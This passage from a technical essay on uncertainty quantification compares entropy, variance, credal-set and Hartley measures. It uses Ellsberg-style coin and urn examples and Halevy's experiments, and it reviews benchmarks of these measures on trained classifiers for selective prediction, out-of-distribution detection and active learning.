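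Suppose winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, so the ticket's expected utility is θ. Let φ be the square root. For the fair coin, the value is √0.5, which squares to 0.5. For the unknown coin, the average of √θ is 2/3, which squares to 4/9, or about 0.44. For the trick coin, the average is 1/2, which squares to 0.25. The decision-maker therefore values a ticket on the unknown coin the same as a ticket on a coin known to land heads with probability 0.44. A ticket on tails has the same value, so the two probabilities add up to about 0.89 instead of 1, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

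| Coin | Averaging over Q | Smooth model, square root | Smooth model, logarithm | Segal's model, f(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Unknown | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Trick | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The surprise, −log₂, of the values in the logarithm's column is 1 bit, 1.443 bits and infinity. These are also the pairwise cross-entropies of the three coins, because both calculations average the logarithm of θ over Q. For a coin whose Q is symmetric around 1/2, pairwise cross-entropy therefore describes both a forecaster who relies on one randomly chosen model and a bettor who knows all of Q and whose dislike of its spread follows the logarithm.

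A total built on φ would satisfy the strict condition on mean-preserving spreads, but it would depend on the user's taste. Measures based on expected loss also vary from user to user, since they depend on the loss. However, a hospital can work out its loss from the harm a missed tumour does, but it can't derive φ from any facts about the tumour.

### An experiment with the three coins

*Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) tested these models with four urns of ten balls each. Three of the urns correspond closely to the three coins. One held five red and five black balls. The experimenter set the number of red balls in a second urn by drawing from tickets numbered 0 to 10, and in a third by drawing from two tickets, numbered 0 and 10. The fourth was Ellsberg's urn, whose contents were unknown.

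Each subject bet on a colour of their choice in every urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a random offer was higher than that price, the subject received the offer instead of playing the bet. Otherwise, the bet went ahead. This procedure normally gives subjects an incentive to name their true value. In the original round, 104 people at the University of British Columbia could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn. Another 38 took part in a more careful round with prizes of 20 dollars.

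| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| Unknown | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| Any number of red balls, equally likely | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| All red or all black, equally likely | 0.95 | 7.74 |

Only 23 of the 142 subjects gave the same price to the three urns with known odds, as the reduction rule requires. All but one of these 23 also gave that price to the unknown urn. Among the other 119, only six gave the unknown urn and the five–five urn the same price. Halevy concluded that a theory of ambiguity aversion must also explain why people fail to reduce lotteries whose odds they know.

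Subjects differed in ways the averages don't show. Halevy sorted them by their prices for the three urns with known odds. Across both rounds, 58 fitted Segal's model, 58 fitted the smooth model extended to known odds, 25 behaved as expected-utility theory predicts, and one fitted a worst-case rule. About a third of the subjects' rankings matched no theory exactly, so Halevy assigned those subjects to the closest one.

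The prices for the unknown urn were not used in the sorting, so they provide a check. Segal's model predicts that people who mark down the unknown urn will prefer the all-or-nothing urn to the one with eleven possibilities, and the smooth model predicts the opposite. In the two rounds, the correlations were −0.62 and −0.77 in the Segal group and 0.45 and 0.59 in the smooth group, as predicted. So people who reject averaging divide evenly over whether the unknown coin or the trick coin is worse, just as the critics of entropy do.

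These results describe behaviour, some of which may be error. Subjects set their prices by moving a lever, so a small slip was enough to break an exact tie. In the $20 round, having taken an advanced mathematics course raised the chance of pricing every urn at its expected value from 6% to 40%, but this is weak evidence because there were only 38 people. Among later experiments, *Is it All Connected?* also found a close link between aversion to ambiguity and aversion to compound lotteries. *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* found a much weaker link, and almost a quarter of its subjects who reduced compound lotteries still cared about ambiguity. These subjects all came from the more quantitatively skilled part of the sample, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain their choices.

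*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested policy makers as well as students. Most of them reduced compound lotteries with known odds to single-stage ones when the numbers were simple enough, and the link with ambiguity was much stronger when the first-stage odds were a matter of judgement. This suggests that many people are troubled by not knowing Q for Ellsberg's urn, rather than by the lottery having two stages.

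Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp proposed another explanation, which keeps expected utility. Suppose the player draws two balls with replacement and has to bet on the same colour both times. The chance of losing both bets is 0.25 for the five–five urn, 0.35 for the urn with eleven possibilities and 0.5 for the all-or-nothing urn. A player who dislikes risk therefore has a good reason to prefer the five–five urn, just as the lighthouse keeper has a good reason to worry about two lamps from one batch. People who mostly face related risks like these may carry the preference over to a single draw, where the reason no longer applies.

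### Sure losses and unwelcome information

Defenders of averaging reply that Ellsberg's choices look sensible only because they involve a single decision. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) makes this case at length. It uses a version of Ellsberg's other example, an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio.

Suppose the prize is $10 and a player values every bet by its worst case. A bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the ratio of red to yellow, so it is worth $6.67. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, so it is worth $3.33. A player who holds "black or yellow" will therefore pay $1 to exchange it for "red or yellow". We then draw a ball and announce whether it is yellow. If it isn't, it must be red or black. In the worst case, the probability of red is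 0, since there may be no red balls, and the probability of black is 1/3. The player will now pay another $1 to exchange red for black.

The player ends up with the original bet but has lost $1 if the ball was yellow and $2 otherwise. Someone who averaged over any single Q would never have agreed to both exchanges.

A player who foresees this can avoid it in two ways, both of which Al-Najjar and Weinstein find absurd. The player can refuse to hear whether the ball is yellow, although the information is free, or can stick to the plan and keep red. But sticking to the plan makes the choice between red and black depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, even after everyone knows that the ball is not yellow. In their version of the example, the choice depends on money the player has already spent and can't recover. They suggest that people learn to be wary of unclear odds from dealing with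 opponents who can rig them, and wrongly apply the lesson to urns that nobody is rigging.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that a player who refuses information is trading its value against the value of commitment. Information has a positive value even for someone who dislikes ambiguity, but the player fears that hearing it will lead them to abandon the better plan. A player who could bind themselves to the plan would have no reason to refuse. This answers the charge of sure loss for anyone who looks ahead. However, the player still expects to disagree with their own plan after hearing an ordinary piece of news, which never happens to a forecaster who averages and updates by Bayes's rule.

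Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had shown in 2003 that the worst-case rule avoids such reversals if the structure of the set of probabilities suits the coming news. But in this example, the set would have to include an urn of 120 black balls, even though the player knows the urn isn't all black. With that urn in the set, the worst case for "red or yellow" drops to 0, so the player no longer prefers it to "black or yellow".

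This reply has limited force for a measure of total uncertainty in a single prediction, because the user makes no further choices and receives no new information before the outcome. It matters more for a system that decides what to learn next, because it is hard to defend a learner that would sometimes give something up to avoid seeing a label.

### Whether a uniform distribution represents ignorance

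Halevy's subjects had a definite Q for the urn with eleven equally likely compositions, because they had seen how the experimenter would fill it, but they had none for Ellsberg's urn. A forecaster who uses a uniform Q for both urns describes them identically. Wimmer and colleagues object that knowing nothing about θ is clearly different from knowing that all its values are equally probable, and that a uniform Q cannot express the difference. Peter Walley had already made this objection in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, as had Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets in 1996.

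Some evidence suggests that people treat the unknown urn differently from the uniform one. In Halevy's experiment, average prices were slightly lower for the unknown urn, though the difference was not statistically significant in the larger round. In two earlier experiments he reviews, the uniform urn ranked between the five–five urn and the unknown one.

A uniform Q also depends on how the forecaster describes the coin. Someone who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about θ², the chance of two heads in a row, so they could spread their belief evenly over either one. If θ is uniform, the averaged prediction for heads is 1/2, with an entropy of 1 bit. If θ² is uniform instead, the averaged prediction is 2/3, with an entropy of 0.918 bits.

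For a coin, symmetry justifies a forecast of 1/2, because nothing distinguishes heads from tails and the forecast should not change if we swap their names. But this symmetry fixes only the mean of Q. It holds equally for the fair coin, the trick coin and everything between them, so it cannot justify the 0.279 bits of mutual information that we calculated for the unknown coin. Many yes/no questions also lack this symmetry. "Tumour" and "no tumour" are not interchangeable, so a doctor who knows nothing about a new scanner has no comparable reason to start from 1/2.

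Sundgren and Karlsson (2013), in *Uncertainty Levels of Second-Order Probability*, illustrate the same problem with Miss Julie, who has to bet on three tennis matches. In one match, the players are evenly matched. In another, one player is excellent and the other is an amateur, but she doesn't know which is which. She knows nothing about the remaining match. These matches correspond to the fair coin, the trick coin and the unknown coin. Sundgren and Karlsson can easily write down Q for the first two, but they doubt that any second-level distribution can fully describe the last.

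### Sets of probabilities

The alternative is to use a credal set, the set of probability distributions that the forecaster has not ruled out, without weighting them. For a yes/no outcome it is usually an interval, so a forecaster might say that θ lies between 0.45 and 0.85 without saying which values in that range are more likely. A forecaster can obtain a credal set by replacing the single prior of Bayesian inference with a set of priors and updating each one. Hofman and colleagues' software now supports both credal sets and second-level distributions.

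Most of this literature requires credal sets to be convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The unknown coin's set is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The trick coin's two candidates are 0 and 1, and adding all their mixtures gives the same interval. A convex credal set therefore distinguishes Halevy's unknown and uniform urns but not the unknown coin and the trick coin, the pair used as the main example against entropy. Every measure that takes only the convex set as input must give those two coins the same value.

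The usual measure of total uncertainty is the upper entropy, the highest Shannon entropy of any distribution in the set. For an interval, this is the entropy at the θ closest to 1/2. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports that upper entropy, like Shannon entropy, has an axiomatic justification.

The epistemic part often comes from an older measure. In 1928 Ralph Hartley proposed measuring the uncertainty of a set of n possible outcomes by log₂ n, without using probabilities at all. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) describes the extension to credal sets, which it traces to work by Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral in 2000. The generalized Hartley measure is

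GH = Σ log₂|A| × m(A)

where the sum runs over all non-empty sets A of outcomes, and |A| is the number of outcomes in A. To find m(A), we start from the lower probability of A, the smallest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and subtract whatever the smaller sets inside A already account for.

When θ is between 0.45 and 0.85, the lower probability of heads is 0.45 and the lower probability of tails is 0.15. These add up to 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 belongs to "heads or tails" because the forecaster cannot say how to divide it. GH multiplies the shares for single outcomes by log₂ 1 = 0 and the remaining 0.4 by log₂ 2 = 1, which gives 0.4. For a yes/no outcome, GH always equals the width of the interval.

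| Credal set for θ | Upper entropy | Generalized Hartley measure | Lower entropy | Entropy of the average, uniform Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 bit | 0.4 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 0.45 to 0.85 | 1 bit | 0.4 | 0.610 | 0.934 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.971 bits | 0.4 | 0 | 0.722 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wimmer and colleagues found it strange that the interval from 0.45 to 0.85 had a lower total than the trick coin. Upper entropy removes that oddity, but only by giving 1 bit to every interval that contains 1/2. If a forecaster starts with no idea about a coin and gradually narrows θ down to exactly 1/2, the total stays at 1 bit throughout. Critics objected that entropy gives different states of knowledge the same value, but upper entropy creates more such ties than it removes.

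### A worst-case reading of upper entropy

Upper entropy makes more sense as an answer to a different decision problem, in which the forecaster is scored by log loss and wants to keep the expected loss low for the worst θ in the set. For the interval from 0.45 to 0.85, a forecast of 1/2 gives an expected loss of exactly 1 bit whatever θ is, and no other forecast has a lower worst-case expected loss. For the interval from 0.6 to 1, the best forecast by this criterion is 0.6, and its worst-case expected loss is 0.971 bits. Grünwald and Dawid proved that, under mild conditions, the lowest achievable worst-case expected loss for a convex set equals the highest entropy in the set.

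A forecaster with a uniform Q on 0.45 to 0.85 announces 0.65 and expects to lose 0.934 bits. The expected loss is only 0.755 bits if θ is really 0.85, but 1.113 bits if θ is 0.45. The cautious forecaster announces 0.5 and loses 1 bit whatever θ is, which is worse on average under Q but better in the worst case. Upper entropy is therefore still the expected loss of the best forecast of Y, but "best" now means having the smallest worst-case expected loss. Greater ignorance of θ raises upper entropy only when it adds a possible value of θ closer to 0.5 than any already considered.

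Klibanoff and colleagues raise a difficulty for worst-case rules in general. If the set contains every θ the person thinks possible, the rule assumes an extreme dislike of ambiguity. If the person is less cautious, we have to shrink the set to match their choices, and it then reflects their attitude to ambiguity as well as their beliefs. A measure computed from an interval of 0.3 to 0.7 therefore cannot distinguish someone who has ruled out all other values from someone who has ruled out nothing but is less averse to ambiguity.

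### Splitting the total for a credal set

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes two common ways to divide upper entropy. One takes the generalized Hartley measure as the epistemic part and calls the remainder aleatoric. For the interval from 0.45 to 0.85, this gives 0.4 epistemic and 0.6 aleatoric. But every θ in that interval has an entropy of at least 0.610, so the aleatoric part is slightly below the lowest possible true value. With no information about the coin, the aleatoric part is 0, although the coin may well be fair.

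The other method treats the lower entropy, the smallest entropy of any member of the set, as the aleatoric part and the rest as epistemic. This gives the aleatoric part a clear meaning, the least randomness the coin could have. However, *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) points out that the epistemic part can stay the same when the set grows. For example, an interval from 0.5 to 0.9 has an upper entropy of 1 bit and a lower entropy of 0.469. Extending it down to 0.1 doubles its width but changes neither entropy, so the epistemic part remains 0.531 bits.

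The Hartley measure has no such problem, but it takes a lot of computation. It sums over every non-empty set of outcomes, and there are 1,023 such sets for ten labels and more than a million for twenty. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) describes it as very difficult to use with more than five or six labels and uses upper and lower entropy instead. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker concluded in their 2022 critical analysis of credal measures that dividing the total sensibly is a hard problem for credal sets too.

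One could also add the Hartley measure to the upper entropy instead of subtracting it. The sum is 1 for the fair coin, 1.4 for the interval from 0.45 to 0.85 and 2 for the unknown coin. It is a single number that rises when the only change is that the forecaster knows less, which is what the critics of entropy wanted. But it is also 2 for the trick coin, and it has no evident interpretation as a loss. Nothing explains why one unit of interval width should count as much as one bit of entropy.

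### Combining weights with the worst case

Mork generalized Shannon entropy to credal sets in 2013, with one measure for convex sets whose members have no weights and another for sets with a second-level distribution over their members. Sundgren and Karlsson give the formula for the weighted version, which Mork named after Gärdenfors and Sahlin:

max over θ of −Σ θ_k E_Q[log₂ θ′_k]

Here θ′ is a random draw from Q, as in pairwise cross-entropy. Pairwise cross-entropy also averages over the true distribution θ, while Mork's measure uses the least favourable θ in the set. When Q puts all its mass on one candidate, the measure equals Shannon entropy.

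For the three coins, Mork's measure gives the same values as pairwise cross-entropy, because with a symmetric Q every true θ leads to the same expected loss. The two measures differ when Q is asymmetric. For a uniform Q from 0.45 to 0.85, the entropy of the average is 0.934 bits, pairwise cross-entropy is 0.980 bits and Mork's measure is 1.171 bits. The last figure exceeds the upper entropy of 1 bit because it pessimistically combines an unfavourable truth with a forecaster who relies on a random candidate. The forecaster could announce 1/2 instead.

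### What it takes for a credal set to learn

Using a set of distributions instead of a single Q still requires choosing which ones to include. Suppose we represent ignorance about a coin by all the Beta(a, b) priors with a + b = 2, which include the uniform distribution. Before any tosses, their averaged probabilities of heads range from 0 to 1. After k heads in n tosses, they range from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). Nine heads and nine tails narrow the interval to 0.45–0.55.

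The width of this interval, and therefore its generalized Hartley measure, is 2/(n + 2). This is also the uncertainty in subjective logic when the constant r is 2. The width falls with every toss, as the pairwise divergence of a Beta distribution does, so it reflects the weight of the evidence. The upper entropy in this example, however, stays at 1 bit.

This result depends heavily on the restriction to a + b = 2. With a + b = 10, the same eighteen tosses leave an interval from 0.32 to 0.68. If we allow every value of a + b, some priors have a sum so large that eighteen tosses barely change them, and the interval still covers everything between 0 and 1. No finite number of tosses would narrow it. A forecaster who wants to learn from experience must therefore limit a + b, and complete ignorance gives no basis for choosing the limit.

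## What tests on trained classifiers show

We can calculate every measure exactly for a coin because we choose θ and Q, but nobody knows θ for a photograph. Most data sets give one label per image, and one label, like one toss, can't show whether the probability behind it was 0.6 or 0.9. Researchers therefore can't compare a measure with the true uncertainty, so they judge it by how useful it is in practical tasks.

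If we knew θ, we could calculate the true aleatoric uncertainty and the expected loss of any forecast, but we still would not know whether ignorance of θ should count towards total uncertainty.

### What a task can test

Researchers mainly test uncertainty measures on three tasks. In selective prediction, a classifier declines to classify the inputs it is most uncertain about, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. In out-of-distribution detection, it has to tell unfamiliar inputs from ones that resemble its training data. In active learning, it chooses which inputs to have labelled. Researchers usually report detection results as an AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

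All three tasks depend only on how a measure ranks inputs. For yes/no predictions, the entropy, variance and error-rate totals rank inputs identically, so their scores can differ only when there are three or more labels.

The ranking also depends on Q. If five networks make the same confident mistake, no summary of their predictions can reveal it. A measure may therefore score poorly because of the networks, or score well because it happens to compensate for a flaw in Q.

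Selective prediction also may not show any benefit from distinguishing uncertainty that the networks share from disagreement among them. Suppose that for a hundred images, every network puts the probability of "cat" at 1/2, and for another hundred, half the networks are certain of "cat" and half are certain of "dog". If Q is accurate, the averaged prediction is wrong on about fifty images in each group, so a measure that separates the groups, as the critics want, has no advantage. Such a measure can beat the entropy of the average only if Q is inaccurate, something other than the average makes the predictions, or the task uses a loss other than log loss.

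### More data, more noise and unfamiliar shapes

Wimmer and colleagues tested the measures more directly, by changing the data and checking whether the measures changed as expected. They used ensembles of ten networks, and also Laplace approximations, which sample parameters from a normal distribution fitted around those of a single trained network. The main data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

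They first increased the training data from 1% to 100% of what was available. Total uncertainty and mutual information fell, as expected. They had also predicted that the expected entropy, which is the aleatoric estimate, would rise towards its final value, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. They took this as a sign that the aleatoric estimate is unreliable when data are scarce.

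This result is less damaging than it sounds. Most digits have an almost certain label, so their true aleatoric uncertainty is close to 0, and an estimate that starts above 0 has to come down. Exact calculations for the unknown coin show the same effect, with expected entropy falling from 0.721 to 0.408 bits after eight heads. The other complaint, that mutual information was low for small training sets even though the networks performed poorly, is harder to dismiss. But if the networks in an ensemble make similar errors, every measure of their disagreement will be low.

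Next, they reduced the resolution of the images, down to 3 × 3 pixels at one setting. Expected entropy rose, while mutual information mostly stayed very low even as accuracy fell sharply. They had expected mutual information to rise somewhat, but it is not clear that it should, since a digit made of nine pixels is ambiguous however much data a network was trained on.

In the last test, the learners were trained to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested on near-squares and irregular polygons. The near-squares mainly increased the ensemble's aleatoric estimate and the Laplace approximation's epistemic estimate. The polygons increased the total for both, but the Laplace approximation's total was about five times as high as the ensemble's. Both used the same formulas and data, so the difference came from Q.

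Wimmer and colleagues concluded that the total behaved "fairly sensibly", but that its division into parts often seemed implausible. Their experiments therefore support their criticism of the parts more than their criticism of the total. Their objection to the total concerns cases where the spread of Q changes while the average stays fixed, and none of the experiments tested such a case.

### Refusing doubtful cases

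In their paper on variance, Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They ranked images by uncertainty, first with entropy-based measures and then with variance-based ones. As they rejected the most uncertain images, accuracy on the rest was almost the same for both kinds of measure. This is unsurprising, because entropy and variance rank images in almost the same order when nearly all the probability falls on two labels.

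The choice of measure matters more when the probability is spread over several labels. A classifier that uses entropy rejects an averaged prediction of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) before one of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), even though its best guess is less likely to be wrong in the first case.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman and colleagues worked out the best order for rejecting inputs. Each point on the curve is the average loss on the inputs the classifier keeps, which is lowest when it keeps those with the lowest expected loss. The best score for ranking inputs is therefore the total uncertainty for the task's loss. They tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that classified land by its type of forest cover, and evaluated it by log loss, Brier loss and the number of errors. The matching total gave the best curve each time, with the largest advantage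 when they counted errors. This supports the expected-loss account of uncertainty, but all three totals depend only on the average of Q, so the test does not show whether the spread of Q should count.

The 2024 benchmark by Schweighofer and colleagues includes totals that depend on the spread. They trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. The predictions came from one fixed network, from the average, or from a network newly drawn for each image. They let the classifier refuse up to half of the images and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The table gives their results in percent, averaged over the data sets and five runs. The fixed network's total is the expected cross-entropy between that network and a newly drawn one.

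| Source of the predictions | Entropy of the average | Pairwise cross-entropy | Fixed network's total | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 88.12 | 88.22 | 88.24 | 79.67 |
| Average | 90.23 | 90.30 | 89.46 | 83.02 |
| Fresh draw | 88.79 | 88.90 | 87.96 | 80.53 |

Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty measure should match the predictor. The evidence is clear when the average makes the predictions. The fixed network's total then scores 0.77 points below the entropy of the average, and results vary by less than 0.1 points between runs. When the fixed network makes the predictions, its total scores only 0.12 points above the entropy of the average, which is about as much as results vary between runs.

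Pairwise cross-entropy beats the entropy of the average by about 0.1 points in every row, including the one where the average makes the predictions. If Q were accurate, sensitivity to the spread should not help in that row. Perhaps the networks are overconfident, and their disagreement identifies images where the average is overconfident too. The task also counts errors, and neither measure is ideal for that. This small lead is therefore weak evidence that total uncertainty should include ignorance of θ.

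Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, propose a score that combines the forecast with the networks' disagreement. They argue that someone deciding whether to trust a prediction only needs to know how well the most probable label is separated from the runner-up. They take the gap between the two averaged probabilities and divide it by the sum of their standard deviations across the networks. Calling this ratio r and the higher probability p, the score is

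1 − (1 − e^(−r)) × p

When the networks agree closely and the labels are not tied, the score is almost 1 − p, the probability that the best guess is wrong. Disagreement raises the score. For example, if the average is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", increasing the standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.3 raises the score from 0.202 to 0.494. But when the average is 1/2, the gap is zero and the score is 1 regardless of the spread, so even this measure gives the three coins the same value.

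Gillis and colleagues compared their score with mutual information and pairwise divergence. For ensembles of five networks, its rank correlation with mutual information was 0.962 on CIFAR-10 and 0.774 on CIFAR-100, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its correlations with pairwise divergence were 0.928 and 0.530. They attribute the lower figures on CIFAR-100 to disagreement about improbable labels, which their score ignores by design. They also measured how strongly each score concentrates on a small share of the images. This concentration was 0.759 on CIFAR-10 and 0.549 on CIFAR-100 for their score, compared with 0.775 and 0.591 for mutual information. These results show that the new score resembles the older ones, but they don't show that it is more useful, because neither comparison checks the scores against the classifier's actual errors.

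The paper doesn't claim a general improvement and recommends the score mainly because it takes little computation. Comparing each network in an ensemble of 100 with every other, for instance, means calculating 9,900 divergences. But the score saves less computation than this number suggests, because the average pairwise divergence is, up to a constant factor, the pairwise cross-entropy minus the expected entropy, and both can be calculated in a single pass through the networks.

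Results for language models also vary with the task. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) estimates the two parts of the variance from a single model. Its epistemic estimate reflects how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the model's parameters. On TruthfulQA, where several answers can seem plausible, the combined estimate separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.63, the best average among the methods compared. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it was close to chance.

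### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

Most comparisons on unfamiliar inputs test the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and used them to detect handwritten digits as unfamiliar inputs. Mutual information scored 0.895 and the variance of θ scored 0.882, with standard deviations of about 0.018 over five runs, so the two measures were nearly tied. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, they scored 0.760 and 0.761.

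Hofman and colleagues used the same two data sets to compare three ways of producing Q. The table gives the AUROC for the epistemic part under each loss.

| Source of Q | Log loss (mutual information) | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

Mutual information did best in each row and with two other sets of unfamiliar images. Zero-one loss did worst, probably because its epistemic part ignores differences in confidence about the same label. But switching from dropout to an ensemble raised the score for mutual information by 0.037, while switching from Brier loss to log loss added at most 0.009. The difference between the two papers is even larger, since mutual information from ensembles scored 0.760 in one and 0.872 in the other on the same pair of data sets.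 How the researchers built and trained the networks evidently mattered much more than whether they used entropy or variance.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested measures of both total and epistemic uncertainty on sixteen pairs of data sets. The entropy of the average and pairwise cross-entropy, both total measures, did best overall, and an epistemic measure did best on only one pair. This contradicts the common view that epistemic uncertainty is the right signal for unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that these data sets may contain little noise. If few familiar images are ambiguous, high entropy from any source is a good sign that an image is unfamiliar. Smith and Gal's worry about ambiguous digits would matter more on noisier data. When Schweighofer and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the epistemic measures did better than the total measures at intermediate levels of corruption and about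 equally well at the highest.

The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs has little to do with uncertainty about the label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best detector uses the ratio of an input's density in the unfamiliar data to its density in the familiar data. Neither density depends on θ. For example, a drawing of a cat may be unlike any photograph in the training data and still be obviously a cat. A measure that correctly assigns low uncertainty to its label scores worse on this task as a result.

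### Choosing what to label

Depeweg and colleagues, and later Bickford Smith and colleagues, found that selecting training data by mutual information worked better than selecting it by the entropy of the average. Newer results are less consistent. Schweighofer and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added five more in each round, choosing those with the highest uncertainty. Mutual information and the entropy of the average did equally well, and pairwise divergence was among the worst measures. Random selection did better than every measure until the training set reached about 100 digits. On Fashion-MNIST, where they started with 1,000 labels and added 15 per round, the entropy of the average and the expected entropy both did better than every epistemic measure.

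Hofman and colleagues found that a different measure worked best for choosing which images to label. They compared only epistemic measures, using dropout on MNIST and two sets of medical images, TissueMNIST and BloodMNIST. The measure based on zero-one loss, which had done worst at spotting unfamiliar images, reduced errors fastest. They explain that it mostly selects images for which the candidate predictions favour different labels.

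Paplhám and colleagues show that even a perfect epistemic measure can fail at this task. They used images that several people had labelled and treated the distribution of those labels as the true θ. They could then calculate the regret, which is the network's expected loss minus that of the best possible forecast. Mutual information is an estimate of the regret under log loss. Across the image-classification data sets, the median result of choosing images by their true regret was 0.2% worse than random choice for networks trained on the full distributions of labels, and 4.0% worse for networks trained on one label per image. On a data set of faces labelled by age, it was 2.8% and 7.5% better than random, respectively.

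The regret measures the current network's error on one image, but the value of a label in active learning depends on how much it improves the retrained network on all images. A strange image may have a high regret even if labeling it would barely improve predictions on the others. Poor results in active learning therefore don't prove that a measure misjudges epistemic uncertainty.

### Repeated labels and synthetic data

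Repeated labels also allow a more direct test of uncertainty estimates. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified the images with the highest regret. One of their data sets, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 images. The label frequencies only approximate θ. If the true probability is 1/2, an estimate from fifty labels has a standard error of 0.07. The frequencies also measure how people disagree about a small photograph.

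On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by regret hardly correlated with their ranking by detection of unfamiliar images (0.18 for similar images and 0.04 for very different ones) or by active learning (0.18). The regret ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between two training runs. It agreed closely with the ranking by selective prediction (0.96), because the images with the highest total loss were mostly those with the highest regret.

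The same paper shows when a user should give extra weight to the epistemic part. Suppose a classifier should answer as many inputs as possible while keeping both its average loss and its average regret below set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is to refuse inputs with a high value of

(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty

where λ lies between 1/2 and 1. If only the limit on loss matters, λ is 1/2 and the rule ranks inputs by the ordinary total. If the limit on regret also matters, λ is higher. The rule uses the true values of both parts, which a forecaster has to estimate. With λ = 0.6 and the entropy-based estimates, the fair coin scores 0.400, the unknown coin 0.456 and the trick coin 0.600.

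This is close to what the critics wanted because it is a single number that rises with every mean-preserving spread and has a clear use. But it suits only people who want to limit avoidable loss separately from loss in general, and it still ranks the trick coin above the unknown coin. Researchers can rarely tell from current data whether the extra weight helps, because loss and regret rank most images in nearly the same order. On the two data sets where the rankings clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible trade-offs than using its better estimate alone.

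In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the unknown θ by taking the inputs from 13 real data sets and replacing the outcomes with numbers they generated from random functions plus noise. Because they knew how they had generated the functions and the noise, they could calculate the correct Q for any training sample. They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, which combined the 13 data sets with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two ways of sampling the inputs.

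They define total uncertainty as the expected squared error of the prediction actually made, averaged over the correct Q. The aleatoric part is the variance of the noise. The epistemic part is the variance of the function's value under the correct Q, plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean of that value. This squared distance includes errors that a method's own Q can miss, as when all the networks in an ensemble are wrong in the same way.

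The methods' aleatoric estimates had average rank correlations with the true values of 0.42 to 0.86, and their epistemic estimates had correlations of 0.16 to 0.69. Every method's epistemic estimate tracked the variance under the correct Q better than it tracked the full epistemic part. The true noise and the variance under the correct Q were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average. Some correlation between a method's two estimates is therefore evidently correct, although researchers often treat it as a sign that the method has failed to separate them.

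Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for this kind of test. They trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wines and used their epistemic estimates to pick out red wines. The ranking of methods was close to that in the main benchmark. But red wines lie so far from white ones in these measurements that distance alone identified them with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers matched the red and white wines by distance from the training data, the similarity between the rankings largely disappeared. Ordinary ensembles did best, with an AUROC of 0.666, while the two best methods in the main benchmark scored only 0.534 and 0.547.

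This benchmark ranks methods of estimating uncertainty and does not compare entropy with other measures of total uncertainty. All its tasks predict numbers, but the definition of total uncertainty also covers yes/no outcomes, and for those it gives the three coins the same total for any given forecast. The benchmark's "true" total therefore assumes that total uncertainty is expected loss, which the critics reject.
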